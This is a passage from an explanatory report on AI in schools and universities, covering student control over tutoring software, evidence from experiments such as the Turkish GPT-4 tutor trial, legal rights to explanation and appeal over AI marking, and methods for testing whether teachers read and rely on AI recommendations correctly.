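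An average near zero can hide gains for some students and losses for others. Several older reviews covered in *Learner-Control Effects* found that control worked less well for younger and less able students, although others concluded that it could work for anyone under the right conditions. One plausible reason for the weaker results is that students need to know what they don't understand to choose well, and a pupil who has misunderstood fractions may not realise it.

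*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of student control in a five-week trial at a high school in China. Students marked the physics problems they had got wrong and received AI-written help on paper the next day. Under full control, the student also chose the kind of help: a hint, an explanation of the concept or more practice problems. Under shared control, the student chose only the problem, and the system chose the kind of help. A third group had neither form of control. The table shows the effect on exam scores, in standard deviations, for 266 students grouped by their earlier results.

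| Earlier results | Full control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | +0.38 | +0.31 |
| Middle third | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Bottom third | −0.20 | −0.02 |

Only the +0.38 was statistically significant. Dai and colleagues conclude that strong students benefit from full control and that shared control was less effective. The first claim has some support, but the second is doubtful because the two figures for the top third are close and each subgroup had only about 30 students. More than half of the students in both groups never used the system.

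Full control lowered the bottom third's scores on a learner autonomy questionnaire by 0.38 standard deviations, while shared control had no significant effect. Students under full control got no useful help unless they made a clear request, so they had to work out for themselves what the problem was. In interviews, five of six students from the middle and bottom thirds admitted that they had only glanced at the material or hadn't tried the problems. Students under shared control complained that they didn't know what they would receive or what to do with it.

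In an earlier trial at the same school, teachers required students to submit their wrong answers, and the system sent them similar problems with AI-written hints. Exam scores in the bottom third rose by 0.67 standard deviations. The top third showed no significant gain, and their scores on a questionnaire about managing their own learning fell by 0.48. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend more compulsory support for weaker students and more freedom for stronger ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence comes from subgroups of 10 to 17 students, and a school that grouped students this way would need to move them as they improved.

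Students don't always want to decide for themselves. *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2025) sets out four arrangements: the learner decides, the learner decides with suggestions from the system, the system decides but the learner can override it, or the system decides alone. Four of the 15 or so learners interviewed did not want to make a decision every time they needed help, and two worried that they would lack the discipline to use the control well. A system that decides but can be overridden suits these learners best, because they can leave decisions to the software until it gets something wrong.

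### Seeing and disputing the system's estimate

Students need to know why the software chose an exercise before they can sensibly override that choice. An *open learner model* shows students the system's estimate of what they know, often as a bar for each skill. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) cites studies in which open learner models that also let students select tasks improved learning and increased trust in the system.

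Many tutoring programs calculate the estimate with Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which treats each skill as either learned or not and updates the probability after every answer. The settings that Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, list as defaults for one tutoring platform work like this:

- a student has a 25% chance of knowing the skill at the start
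- a student who doesn't know it has a 20% chance of guessing correctly and a 22% chance of learning it at each attempt
- a student who knows it has a 10% chance of slipping up
- the program treats the skill as mastered at 95%

After one right answer, the probability that the student already knew the skill is (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 60%. Allowing for learning during the attempt raises it to 69%. A second right answer raises it to 93% and a third to 99%, which counts as mastery. But if the student mistypes the third answer, the estimate drops from 93% to 70%, because the program can't distinguish a typing error from a gap in knowledge.

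Students can tell when software misjudges what they know, so some systems let them dispute its estimate. Mr Collins, a language tutor that Susan Bull and Helen Pain described in 1995, displayed its confidence in the student's knowledge beside the student's own and let the student negotiate with it over differences. A sensible program would answer a challenge with a short test instead of accepting the student's word, since a student who wants to finish early has a reason to claim mastery. Without a way to dispute the estimate, students using an open learner model can see its mistakes about them but can't correct them.

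Noh and colleagues used the same kind of model to study how students choose tasks. They took data from 261 students in two areas of mathematics and simulated 1,000 learners, each following a fixed strategy for picking the next skill. They counted *overpractice*, meaning practice of a skill the learner had already mastered.

| How the learner chose | Equation solving | Graph interpretation |
|---|---|---|
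| Average of seven other strategies | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Avoiding any loss of mastery | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Avoiding loss, but choosing only among unmastered skills close to mastery | 1.8 | 3.2 |

In a simulation by Noh and colleagues, cautious learners who hated to see a progress bar go down kept practising skills they had already mastered. Removing mastered skills from the menu eliminated nearly all of this wasted practice, almost by definition, and barely affected learners who already chose well. The simulation leaves out motivation, so it can't show whether a nervous pupil would persist with harder work. The researchers recommend it as a cheap first test before a classroom trial.

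### Streaks, defaults and hidden exits

An open learner model can put pressure on students if they care more about the bar than the skill. Other features are designed to apply pressure. A *streak* counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and returns to zero after a missed day. In consumer research published in 2023, Silverman and Barasch found that people were more likely to continue an activity when a record showed an unbroken streak, and less likely when it showed a broken one. A streak may get a child to practise French every evening, but it may also lead a tired child to rush through the easiest exercise at bedtime, and a child who misses a day through illness may stop altogether.

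Defaults steer students less noticeably. If the next lesson starts automatically after five seconds, students continue unless they decide to stop. If the program preselects an "easy" exercise, many students will do it without considering another.

Radesky and colleagues (2022) examined 133 apps that preschool children in the United States used and found manipulative features in most of them, including false countdowns and characters who urged the child to keep playing. The study covered apps of all kinds, so it doesn't show how common these features are in software that schools choose.

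The clearest regulatory case about leaving an education product dates from 2020, when the company behind ABCmouse, a learning program for young children, agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC charges. The company had advertised "easy cancellation", but according to the FTC, parents who tried to cancel had to get through a long and confusing series of pages. That case was about parents' money, but a school app can make it similarly hard for pupils to avoid the AI by putting the non-AI version of an exercise three menus down.

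The UK's Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office has enforced since 2021, requires online services that children are likely to use to set privacy high by default and not to nudge children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings. The code is mainly about data, so a streak counter that collects nothing extra may comply. It also may not cover a product that handles pupils' data only on a school's instructions, which leaves the school to check the design. The EU's AI Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A reminder that makes pupils feel guilty would probably not meet that threshold.

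Some pressure is in the student's interest. Deducting a mark for each hint discourages *gaming the system*, which *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes as succeeding by exploiting a program's regularities instead of thinking about the material. A student might click through the hints until the last one reveals the answer. But the penalty also deters students who are stuck from asking for help. A program could instead require one attempt before the first hint, which blocks the shortcut and adds little work for a student who is trying to learn.

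### The Turkish mathematics experiment

The best-known test of restricting help from learning software is a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compared two tutors built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints and withheld the answer. A third group of students had only books and notes.

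The experiment covered four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with or without a tutor, and everyone took an exam without help. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results on a scale that can be read as marks out of 100.

| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
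|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | +13.7 (48% higher) | +36.1 (127% higher) |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | −5.4 (17% lower) | −0.4 (no clear difference) |

Students most often asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked it that question, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The researchers still think copying did more harm than wrong answers. If GPT Base's errors had misled students, they would have done worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems it tended to reason about wrongly, but they did not do clearly worse on those questions.

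However, GPT Tutor also differed in that teachers had given it the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of giving the tutor this information.

The 17% loss is also less certain than its fame suggests. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to each tutor, and the main analysis had only 44 classrooms, 13 of them using GPT Base. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the published figures and then applied statistical methods suited to so few groups. The gains in practice held up, but the exam loss did not, since the plausible range ran from a loss of 12.4 marks to a gain of 1.5. Without an adjustment for differences between teachers, the estimated loss shrank from 5.4 marks to 2.0.

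Students more than doubled their practice scores with GPT Tutor, but showed no detectable improvement on the exam, which they took without it. The plausible range for its effect on the exam ran from 4.2 marks lower to 3.3 higher. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have considered it a great success. Students also misjudged their exam performance. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better, and those with GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse.

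### Later experiments on help and learning

Studies from 2026 tested the same worry in other settings and reached different conclusions about how serious it is. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people worked through 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant, while 318 had only worked examples to guide them. Both groups were then given three more problems without help. The people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse. The test came immediately after the help ended, so part of the drop may be due to annoyance at losing a tool rather than a lasting loss of skill.

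*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It has no random assignment and relies on comparing problems that AI could answer easily with those it could answer less easily, and students who had more supervision with those who had less.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use ChatGPT however they liked scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Across 14 other studies, the average gain in learning was 0.19 standard deviations.

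How students used the AI may explain the disagreement. In that experiment, 61% of the students who used AI asked it mainly for explanations, and a week later they were somewhat ahead of students without AI. The 9% who had it write for them were not ahead, but this group was small and had chosen to work that way. Experiments that push students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering students away from ready-made answers raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

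*HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that steers programmers more gently, by guiding them in asking an AI for help. People who used it gained 1.9 points on a knowledge test, while the comparison group gained 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole problem and copied the response.

### When a limit now protects independence later

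Tutoring software that withholds an answer overrides the student's request for the student's own good, which is paternalism in the ordinary sense. Schools routinely do this too, but a teacher who withholds an answer can see a student's frustration and relent.

The case for limiting students' control starts from their own aims. Most want to pass an exam they will sit alone, and the evidence suggests that they misjudge which help will prepare them for it. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. A student who relies on a false belief about how they learn has little informed control. A further argument for younger pupils is what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the right to an open future, under which adults may restrict a child's choices now to preserve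 the choices that child will have as an adult. For example, a pupil who never learns algebra has fewer courses to choose from at 18.

However, a limit that helps on average will hold back some students. A student who has tried a problem for twenty minutes may learn more from a full solution than from a fourth hint. Students also need practice in choosing help, which they don't get if a program always decides for them. And a provider can conveniently justify any restriction by saying it protects learning, including one that keeps students on its app for longer.

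These objections apply more to permanent and unexplained limits than to limits in general. Viberg and colleagues report that workshop participants favoured restricting AI at first and expanding its role as students gain skill. A tutor could withhold the solution until the student has made two attempts, explain why, and stop withholding it once the student solves similar problems alone. A teacher should be able to lift the limit for a student with a good reason. The provider should show that the limit improves students' unaided work, because even the careful tutor in Turkey did not improve it. The case for limits is weaker for adults, so a university could reasonably make hints the default but let students switch to full answers in practice exercises.

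Limits on AI help may be most useful to students with the least support elsewhere. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning better if it isn't allowed to give answers and focuses on strategy and reflection. These students are also the least likely to have someone at home who can explain a missing step, so when a hint doesn't help, the software should quickly direct them to a person.

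### Notice and explanation

When software helps decide a grade or a place on a course, control means being able to find out what happened and challenge it, rather than choosing among exercises. Students first need to know that software was involved. A line in the enrolment papers might satisfy the AI Act's duty to tell people about listed systems, but a student who gets a grade two years later will have forgotten it. A notice beside the grade would help more, especially if it stated whether a person had read the work. The Texas score reports don't include this information.

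Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The school or university must provide these, not the software company. Students are unlikely to get much use from this right before December 2027.

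For a failed essay, a proper answer might be that the program proposed 38, a lecturer read the essay and kept the mark, and the essay lost most of its marks for ignoring the second half of the question. "We use AI to support consistent marking" would not explain the system's role or the decision. The right to an explanation doesn't cover most practice software, which falls outside the high-risk class, and it doesn't include a right to have the mark changed. If a lecturer follows good practice by marking the essay before seeing the program's figure, and then keeps the original mark, the university could argue that the right doesn't apply because it didn't base the decision on the program's output.

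Data protection law already gives students a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit check, that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it could help to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A student, for example, might learn that one more correct answer would have secured a place in the higher class.

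### Appeals and academic judgement

An explanation is of little use to a student who can't appeal, and universities in England and Wales have strong protection against appeals over marks. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles students' complaints, from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university lost a page or broke its own rules, but not that the essay deserved a higher mark.

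Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking puts this protection at risk. The OIA defines academic judgement as one where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The rule therefore depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view, which the OIA can investigate as a question of fact. If a lecturer accepted a program's mark of 58 without reading the essay, the university would be defending the mark as expert opinion when no expert had formed one.

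In a case from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to an AI-detection tool. That defence worked because the marker could describe marking the dissertation. A marker who had checked a machine's draft would have to describe that instead.

A lecturer who reads an essay properly and agrees with the program's grade has still formed a view. Second markers in universities often see the first marker's grade and comments, and few people would say that they exercise no judgement. But seeing the program's grade may have influenced the lecturer's view, and Ofqual warns of this "anchoring effect" in a working paper quoted by Wonkhe. Ofqual observes that the effect is avoided when the person and the program mark separately, but admits that there is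 "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every answer. A university may therefore not be able to gain efficiency and prevent anchoring on the same essay.

Storing the lecturer's own mark before the program's appears would settle many of these disputes, because the university could prove that the lecturer had made a judgement. Without that proof, the fair remedy is a fresh mark from someone who has seen neither earlier mark, even where the rules would normally refuse an appeal. Marking the work again would cost money, but so does defending a mark that no one can explain. The student should not have to risk a fee, as families in Texas do, or a lower mark to ask for one.

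### What students think of AI marking

In surveys, students tend to object to academics using AI to mark. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students distrusted AI as a grader, and others in which they called AI tools unreliable or missed a personal touch in the feedback. Many of the same students use AI constantly for their own work. These attitudes can be consistent, because a student can discard a chatbot's bad suggestion but has to accept a bad grade.

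The surveys are hard to interpret because "AI marking" covers many kinds of marking. Wonkhe points out that students might answer differently if they knew what kind of work was involved, whether a person took part, and whether marking became more consistent. The Washington pilot suggests they would, because students there welcomed the AI's comments as long as their teachers stayed involved.

Copeland, who manages quality assurance at a business school, thinks students lose something even when the AI's comments are good, because they came partly for the lecturer's expertise. But a lecturer who marks fifty 1,500-word essays and writes 200 words on each has to read and write 85,000 words, about the length of a novel. The lecturer could let AI comment on drafts, leaving students free to ignore or dispute its comments, and save their own time for the graded version.

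## How to test whether users understand a recommendation

The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing high-risk software can interpret its output correctly, but it doesn't set a test for this. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the Act gives providers of hiring software detailed duties but little practical guidance. They turn the duties into a checklist of questions for developers. Developers answering a checklist can only guess how a tired counsellor will read a red label, so someone has to test the screen with counsellors.

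A good test asks people what a recommendation means and also records what they do with it, because reading a recommendation correctly and using it well are separate skills. One counsellor may overestimate how many red-labelled pupils will drop out, yet do no harm because they talk to every pupil before acting. Another may understand the label perfectly and still follow it when it is wrong.

### Misread dashboards and satisfied users

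Many teachers and students see recommendations on a *dashboard*, a screen of charts and labels about learning. In 2014, *Exploring students' interpretation of feedback delivered through learning analytics dashboards* noted that nobody was sure how well students could interpret dashboards. *From Students with Love* (2020), a study of university students, still described designers as relying on assumptions about how students read dashboards.

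School Wise Press reports in a blog post, *high rate of errors of interpretation when teachers are left alone*, that Jenny Rankin, a former school district assessment lead, found in her doctoral research that teachers misinterpreted test results 48% of the time. The figure is second-hand, and the rate must depend on the reports and questions she used, so it is weak evidence about other dashboards.

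Satisfaction surveys can easily miss such errors because a wrong reading often feels as easy as a right one. Donohoe and Costello (2020), in *Data Visualisation Literacy in Higher Education*, surveyed staff at an Irish university about a dashboard of student results. Of the 18 people whose answers they analysed, 72% agreed that the charts were useful. The same people answered 24 multiple-choice questions about the kinds of charts on the dashboard. They did well on most, but only a third correctly answered each of two questions about a stacked area chart.

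Donohoe and Costello also report that staff who were more overconfident scored lower. This result follows partly from their method, which defines overconfidence as a person's rating of their own skill minus a rating derived from their test score. If all 18 had rated themselves the same, the lowest scorers would have been classed as the most overconfident.

People may also understand each chart but miss what it means for them. In *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild* (2023), 32 of 47 students found a dashboard about a simulation exercise relatively easy to read. Five of those 32 said they could not clearly connect it with their own learning. Others may have had the same difficulty without mentioning it.

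People's reports of how much they rely on software also predict their behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A satisfaction survey is still worth running because teachers may abandon a program they hate, but it can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

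### Five ways to test understanding

Wisconsin's dropout labels are a good example because the rule behind them is public. The rule rated a pupil with a score of 72 and a margin of error of 8 as moderate risk, but a pupil with a better score of 74 and a margin of 3 as high risk.

| Method | Task for a counsellor | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Look at this pupil's page and say everything that goes through your mind | Which parts the counsellor reads, skips or finds confusing | Habits too quick to put into words; careless reading in normal work |
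| Restating | Explain this label to the pupil's parent without using the word "risk" | Whether the counsellor knows what the label claims | Whether the counsellor would question a wrong label |
| Predicting the output | Which label would a pupil with a score of 72 and a margin of 8 get? | Whether the counsellor knows how the program works | Whether the counsellor notices when the program is wrong |
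| Saying what would change it | What would move this pupil from moderate to high risk? | Which facts the counsellor thinks matter | Whether the counsellor weighs those facts sensibly in a real case |
| Seeded errors | Choose which of these pupils to see first, when some labels are wrong | Whether the counsellor catches the errors | Why the counsellor missed one |

Asking users to think aloud is easy and often exposes problems that nobody thought to ask about, but a fluent commentary doesn't prove that the user has understood. Pozdniakov, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers' Dashboard Interpretation*, asked 23 teachers to think aloud while using dashboards about students' online group work. Teachers who were better at reading charts gave deeper interpretations and combined several charts, while the others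 tended to use one chart at a time. Yet the better chart readers were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks correctly, though with so few teachers, the study could have missed a real difference.

The same teachers did not interpret the dashboard more deeply when it highlighted important points and added explanatory text. Some of this guidance helped them complete tasks correctly, but too much seemed to distract them. A provider that adds captions after a failed test should therefore test the new version.

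Asking users to restate a recommendation tests their understanding only if they can't repeat the screen's own words, because a counsellor could say "This pupil is at high risk" just by reading the label. An answer such as "Most pupils like this one still graduated on time, but more of them than usual didn't" shows that the counsellor knows what a red label meant in Wisconsin. Two people should score the answers separately against a list of points that a correct answer must include.

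When asked what would change the label, many counsellors would probably mention worse attendance or test results. Those could lower the score, but the label would also become high risk if the score stayed at 72 and the margin fell below 6.5. The tester should check answers by changing the facts and rerunning the program, because the program's explanation of what matters may be wrong.

### Predicting software and catching its mistakes

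In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; conference version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can predict what a program will do are better at noticing when it is wrong. They ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which showed how much it added to the price for each bathroom or square foot. Others saw only the model's predicted prices. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All participants saw the same apartments and nearly the same predicted prices.

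In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the clear model with two facts guessed its predictions best. They did not follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. Yet they said they were more confident in it than people who saw only the eight-fact model's prices were in that model, so stated confidence again did not reliably show how closely people followed a model.

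The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same result.

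In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

A teacher could similarly learn that a marking program gives long essays high marks and predict its grades well, but fail to notice when it gives a high mark to a long essay that never answers the question. The study's participants were online workers pricing apartments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to schools. Still, the result is a strong reason to test separately whether users can predict a program's recommendations and whether they can catch its errors.

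### A question about dropout flags

A short comprehension question can distinguish several kinds of misunderstanding. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 pupils will leave school early. The software flags 200 pupils, 70 of whom will leave. The tester asks, "Of every 100 pupils the software flags, how many will leave?"

The answer is 35, because 70 of the 200 flagged pupils leave. The wrong answers are more informative than the score.

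| Answer | Likely misreading |
|---|---|
| 100 | A flag means that the pupil will certainly leave |
| 70 | The software finds 70 of the 100 leavers, so 70 of every 100 flagged pupils must leave |
| 65 | The person has counted the flagged pupils who stay |
| 50 | The software has found all 100 leavers among its 200 flags |
| 20 | The person has given the share of all pupils whom the software flags |
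| 10 | A flag makes no difference, so flagged pupils leave as often as everyone else |

The answer 70 is probably the most dangerous, because it doubles the apparent risk and comes from a figure that a provider might well advertise ("finds 70% of pupils who leave"). It is also ambiguous, since a careless reader might just copy the number 70. If the question had 80 leavers, 60 of them among the 200 flagged pupils, the right answer would be 30. A person who copied the number would answer 60, and one who confused the two percentages would answer 75.

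A second question should cover the pupils without a flag: "Of the 800 pupils the software does not flag, how many will leave?" The answer is 30, or about four in every 100. Users who answer "none" have taken the missing flag as a guarantee that a pupil will stay.

If the question supplies all these numbers, it mainly tests arithmetic. The tester should instead show the person the real screen and ask for an estimate based on it. A counsellor who gets 35 from a table of numbers but guesses 80 from a red label understands percentages but not the label. The tester should also ask how the person reached the answer, since some correct answers will be guesses.

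### Counting right and wrong decisions

When the tester knows which recommendations are right and which are wrong, the simplest measures are the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override and the share of right ones that they accept. Combining the two into one figure can hide differences between them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

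Acceptance rates have another weakness. A teacher who accepts a right grade may have followed the program, or may have reached the same grade alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording a first judgement, showing the advice and then recording a final judgement. They count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

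relative AI reliance = (wrong first judgements that right advice corrected) / (all wrong first judgements that met right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first judgements that the person kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first judgements that met wrong advice)

Suppose a teacher decides whether each of 100 essays should pass, sees the program's decision and then decides again.

| First judgement | Program | Essays | What the teacher does |
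|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Keeps all 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Corrects 12, keeps 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 7, changes 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps all 5 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. Right decisions rise from 75 to 84, but the program alone would have got 85 right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the final decisions beat both the person and the software working alone, so this teacher's reliance narrowly misses that standard. A school might reasonably be satisfied anyway, since it has other reasons to keep a teacher involved.

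Both ratios are necessary because a person who never changes their mind scores a perfect 1 for self-reliance and 0 for AI reliance. An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how using only one ratio can mislead. They asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the answers of 199. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

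| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

When people in the first group disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong (100% minus the 71.9% self-reliance rate). Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates indicate that people were reluctant to change their minds whether the AI was right or wrong. With highlighted words, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests slightly better judgement, but final accuracy was still only 56% on a task where guessing would give 50%.

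The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more good advice than explanations that only listed the case's features. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. A provider could report either result alone and sound convincing.

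For marks on a scale, testers can use the *weight of advice*, which Rosbach and colleagues define as (F − I)/(A − I), where *I* is the initial mark, *A* the advice and *F* the final mark. Unlike the reliance formula in the pathology study, it shows the direction of the change. If a teacher's initial mark is 60 and the program recommends 80, a final mark of 50 gives a weight of −0.5 and a final mark of 90 gives 1.5. The weight is undefined when the initial mark equals the advice. It measures only how far people move towards or away from the advice, so testers still have to check whether they moved towards the right mark.

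All these measures require a first judgement, and the third apartment experiment showed that asking for one can change the result. They suit a screen where teachers grade before seeing the program's grade. If the real screen shows the program's grade at once, the tester should use that screen and measure only acceptance and override rates.

Weight of advice can also become misleading as people get used to the software. In a pilot for the apartment study, people who had seen the simple, clear model began to make first estimates closer to its predictions before seeing them. A teacher who has learned how a program grades may likewise give its likely grade as a "first" judgement. The weight of advice would then fall even though the program's influence had grown.

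### Measuring influence

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) propose a larger set of measures based on the same three steps of first judgement, advice and final judgement. They distinguish agreement, which may exist before anyone sees the advice, from *influence*, the change the advice produces. They applied the measures to four studies in which doctors diagnosed cases with AI help.

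| Study | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Decisions that changed after the advice | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |

The *influence index* is the final decisions' agreement with the AI minus the first decisions' agreement with it, after adjusting both for chance. In the essay example, the teacher agrees with the program on 70 essays at first and on 85 afterwards. If they would agree on half the essays by chance, the adjusted figures are 0.4 and 0.7 and the index is 0.3. The index includes the three bad changes as well as the 12 good ones, so a high index does not necessarily mean that the decisions improved.

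The knee study shows why agreement misleads. The radiologists alone were right 79% of the time, and the AI was right 80%. On a two-way diagnosis, they would agree on about 67% of scans even if neither influenced the other (0.79 × 0.80 for scans both get right, plus 0.21 × 0.20 for scans both get wrong). The study's 71% agreement is barely higher. The exact value of the influence index is doubtful, though, because Campagner and colleagues report an index of zero overall but a positive index for every subgroup of the same radiologists.

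Two further measures compare good and bad responses to the AI. The *automation bias* measure divides the odds that wrong advice overturns a right judgement by the odds that the person keeps a right judgement against wrong advice. The *self-anchoring bias* measure divides the odds that the person keeps a wrong judgement against right advice by the odds that right advice corrects it. A value well above 1 indicates a problem. The essay teacher's automation bias is (3/97)/(7/93), or 0.41, and the teacher's self-anchoring bias is (8/92)/(12/88), or 0.64. The radiologists scored 0.02 for automation bias and 6.94 for self-anchoring, so they ignored good advice much more than they followed bad advice.

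Campagner and colleagues also propose *appropriate influence*, which compares the observed share of appropriate responses with the share expected by chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed share) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The value is 1 if every response is appropriate and 0 if the responses are no better than chance. For the knee scans it was −0.59, which is so low partly because of how the measure defines "appropriate". When a doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the response counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident, so a radiologist who was already certain, and correctly stayed certain, counts as a failure. A school should not make this measure a condition for approving software, because good teachers would score worse for being sure of themselves.

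Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares the main approaches and finds little research on whether their results agree or whether they remain valid in different fields. A school is better off publishing the raw counts so that anyone can calculate the measure they prefer.

### Telling right from wrong

Reviewers can override more wrong recommendations simply by overriding more of everything. *Signal detection theory*, which researchers originally used to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise, separates this willingness to override from the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The measure of that ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

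d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. The measure assumes that reviewers' suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for right recommendations as for wrong ones, which is only roughly true.

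Suppose a provider tests two screens:

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30% | 60% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5% | 34% |
| d′ | −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12 | 0.25 − (−0.41) = 0.67 |
| Overrides per 1,000, if 200 are wrong | 100 | 392 |
| Correct results after review | 820 | 648 |

Users of screen B are worse than users of screen A at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They reduce the number of correct results from 800 to 648, while users of screen A raise it to 820. A provider could still present screen B as the better safeguard, because its users catch twice as many errors and override nearly four times as many recommendations. If users of screen A became suspicious enough to override 60% of wrong recommendations, as users of screen B do, and their d′ stayed the same, they would override only about 19% of right ones, compared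 with 34% for users of screen B.

Screen B could still be preferable, but only if a missed error did almost four times as much harm as a spoiled result, because screen B leaves 60 fewer errors in place than screen A but spoils 232 more correct results. A high d′ doesn't guarantee that a review is worthwhile. If only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, even screen A would reduce the number of correct results from 900 to 885, because of the accuracy condition that applies to every override.

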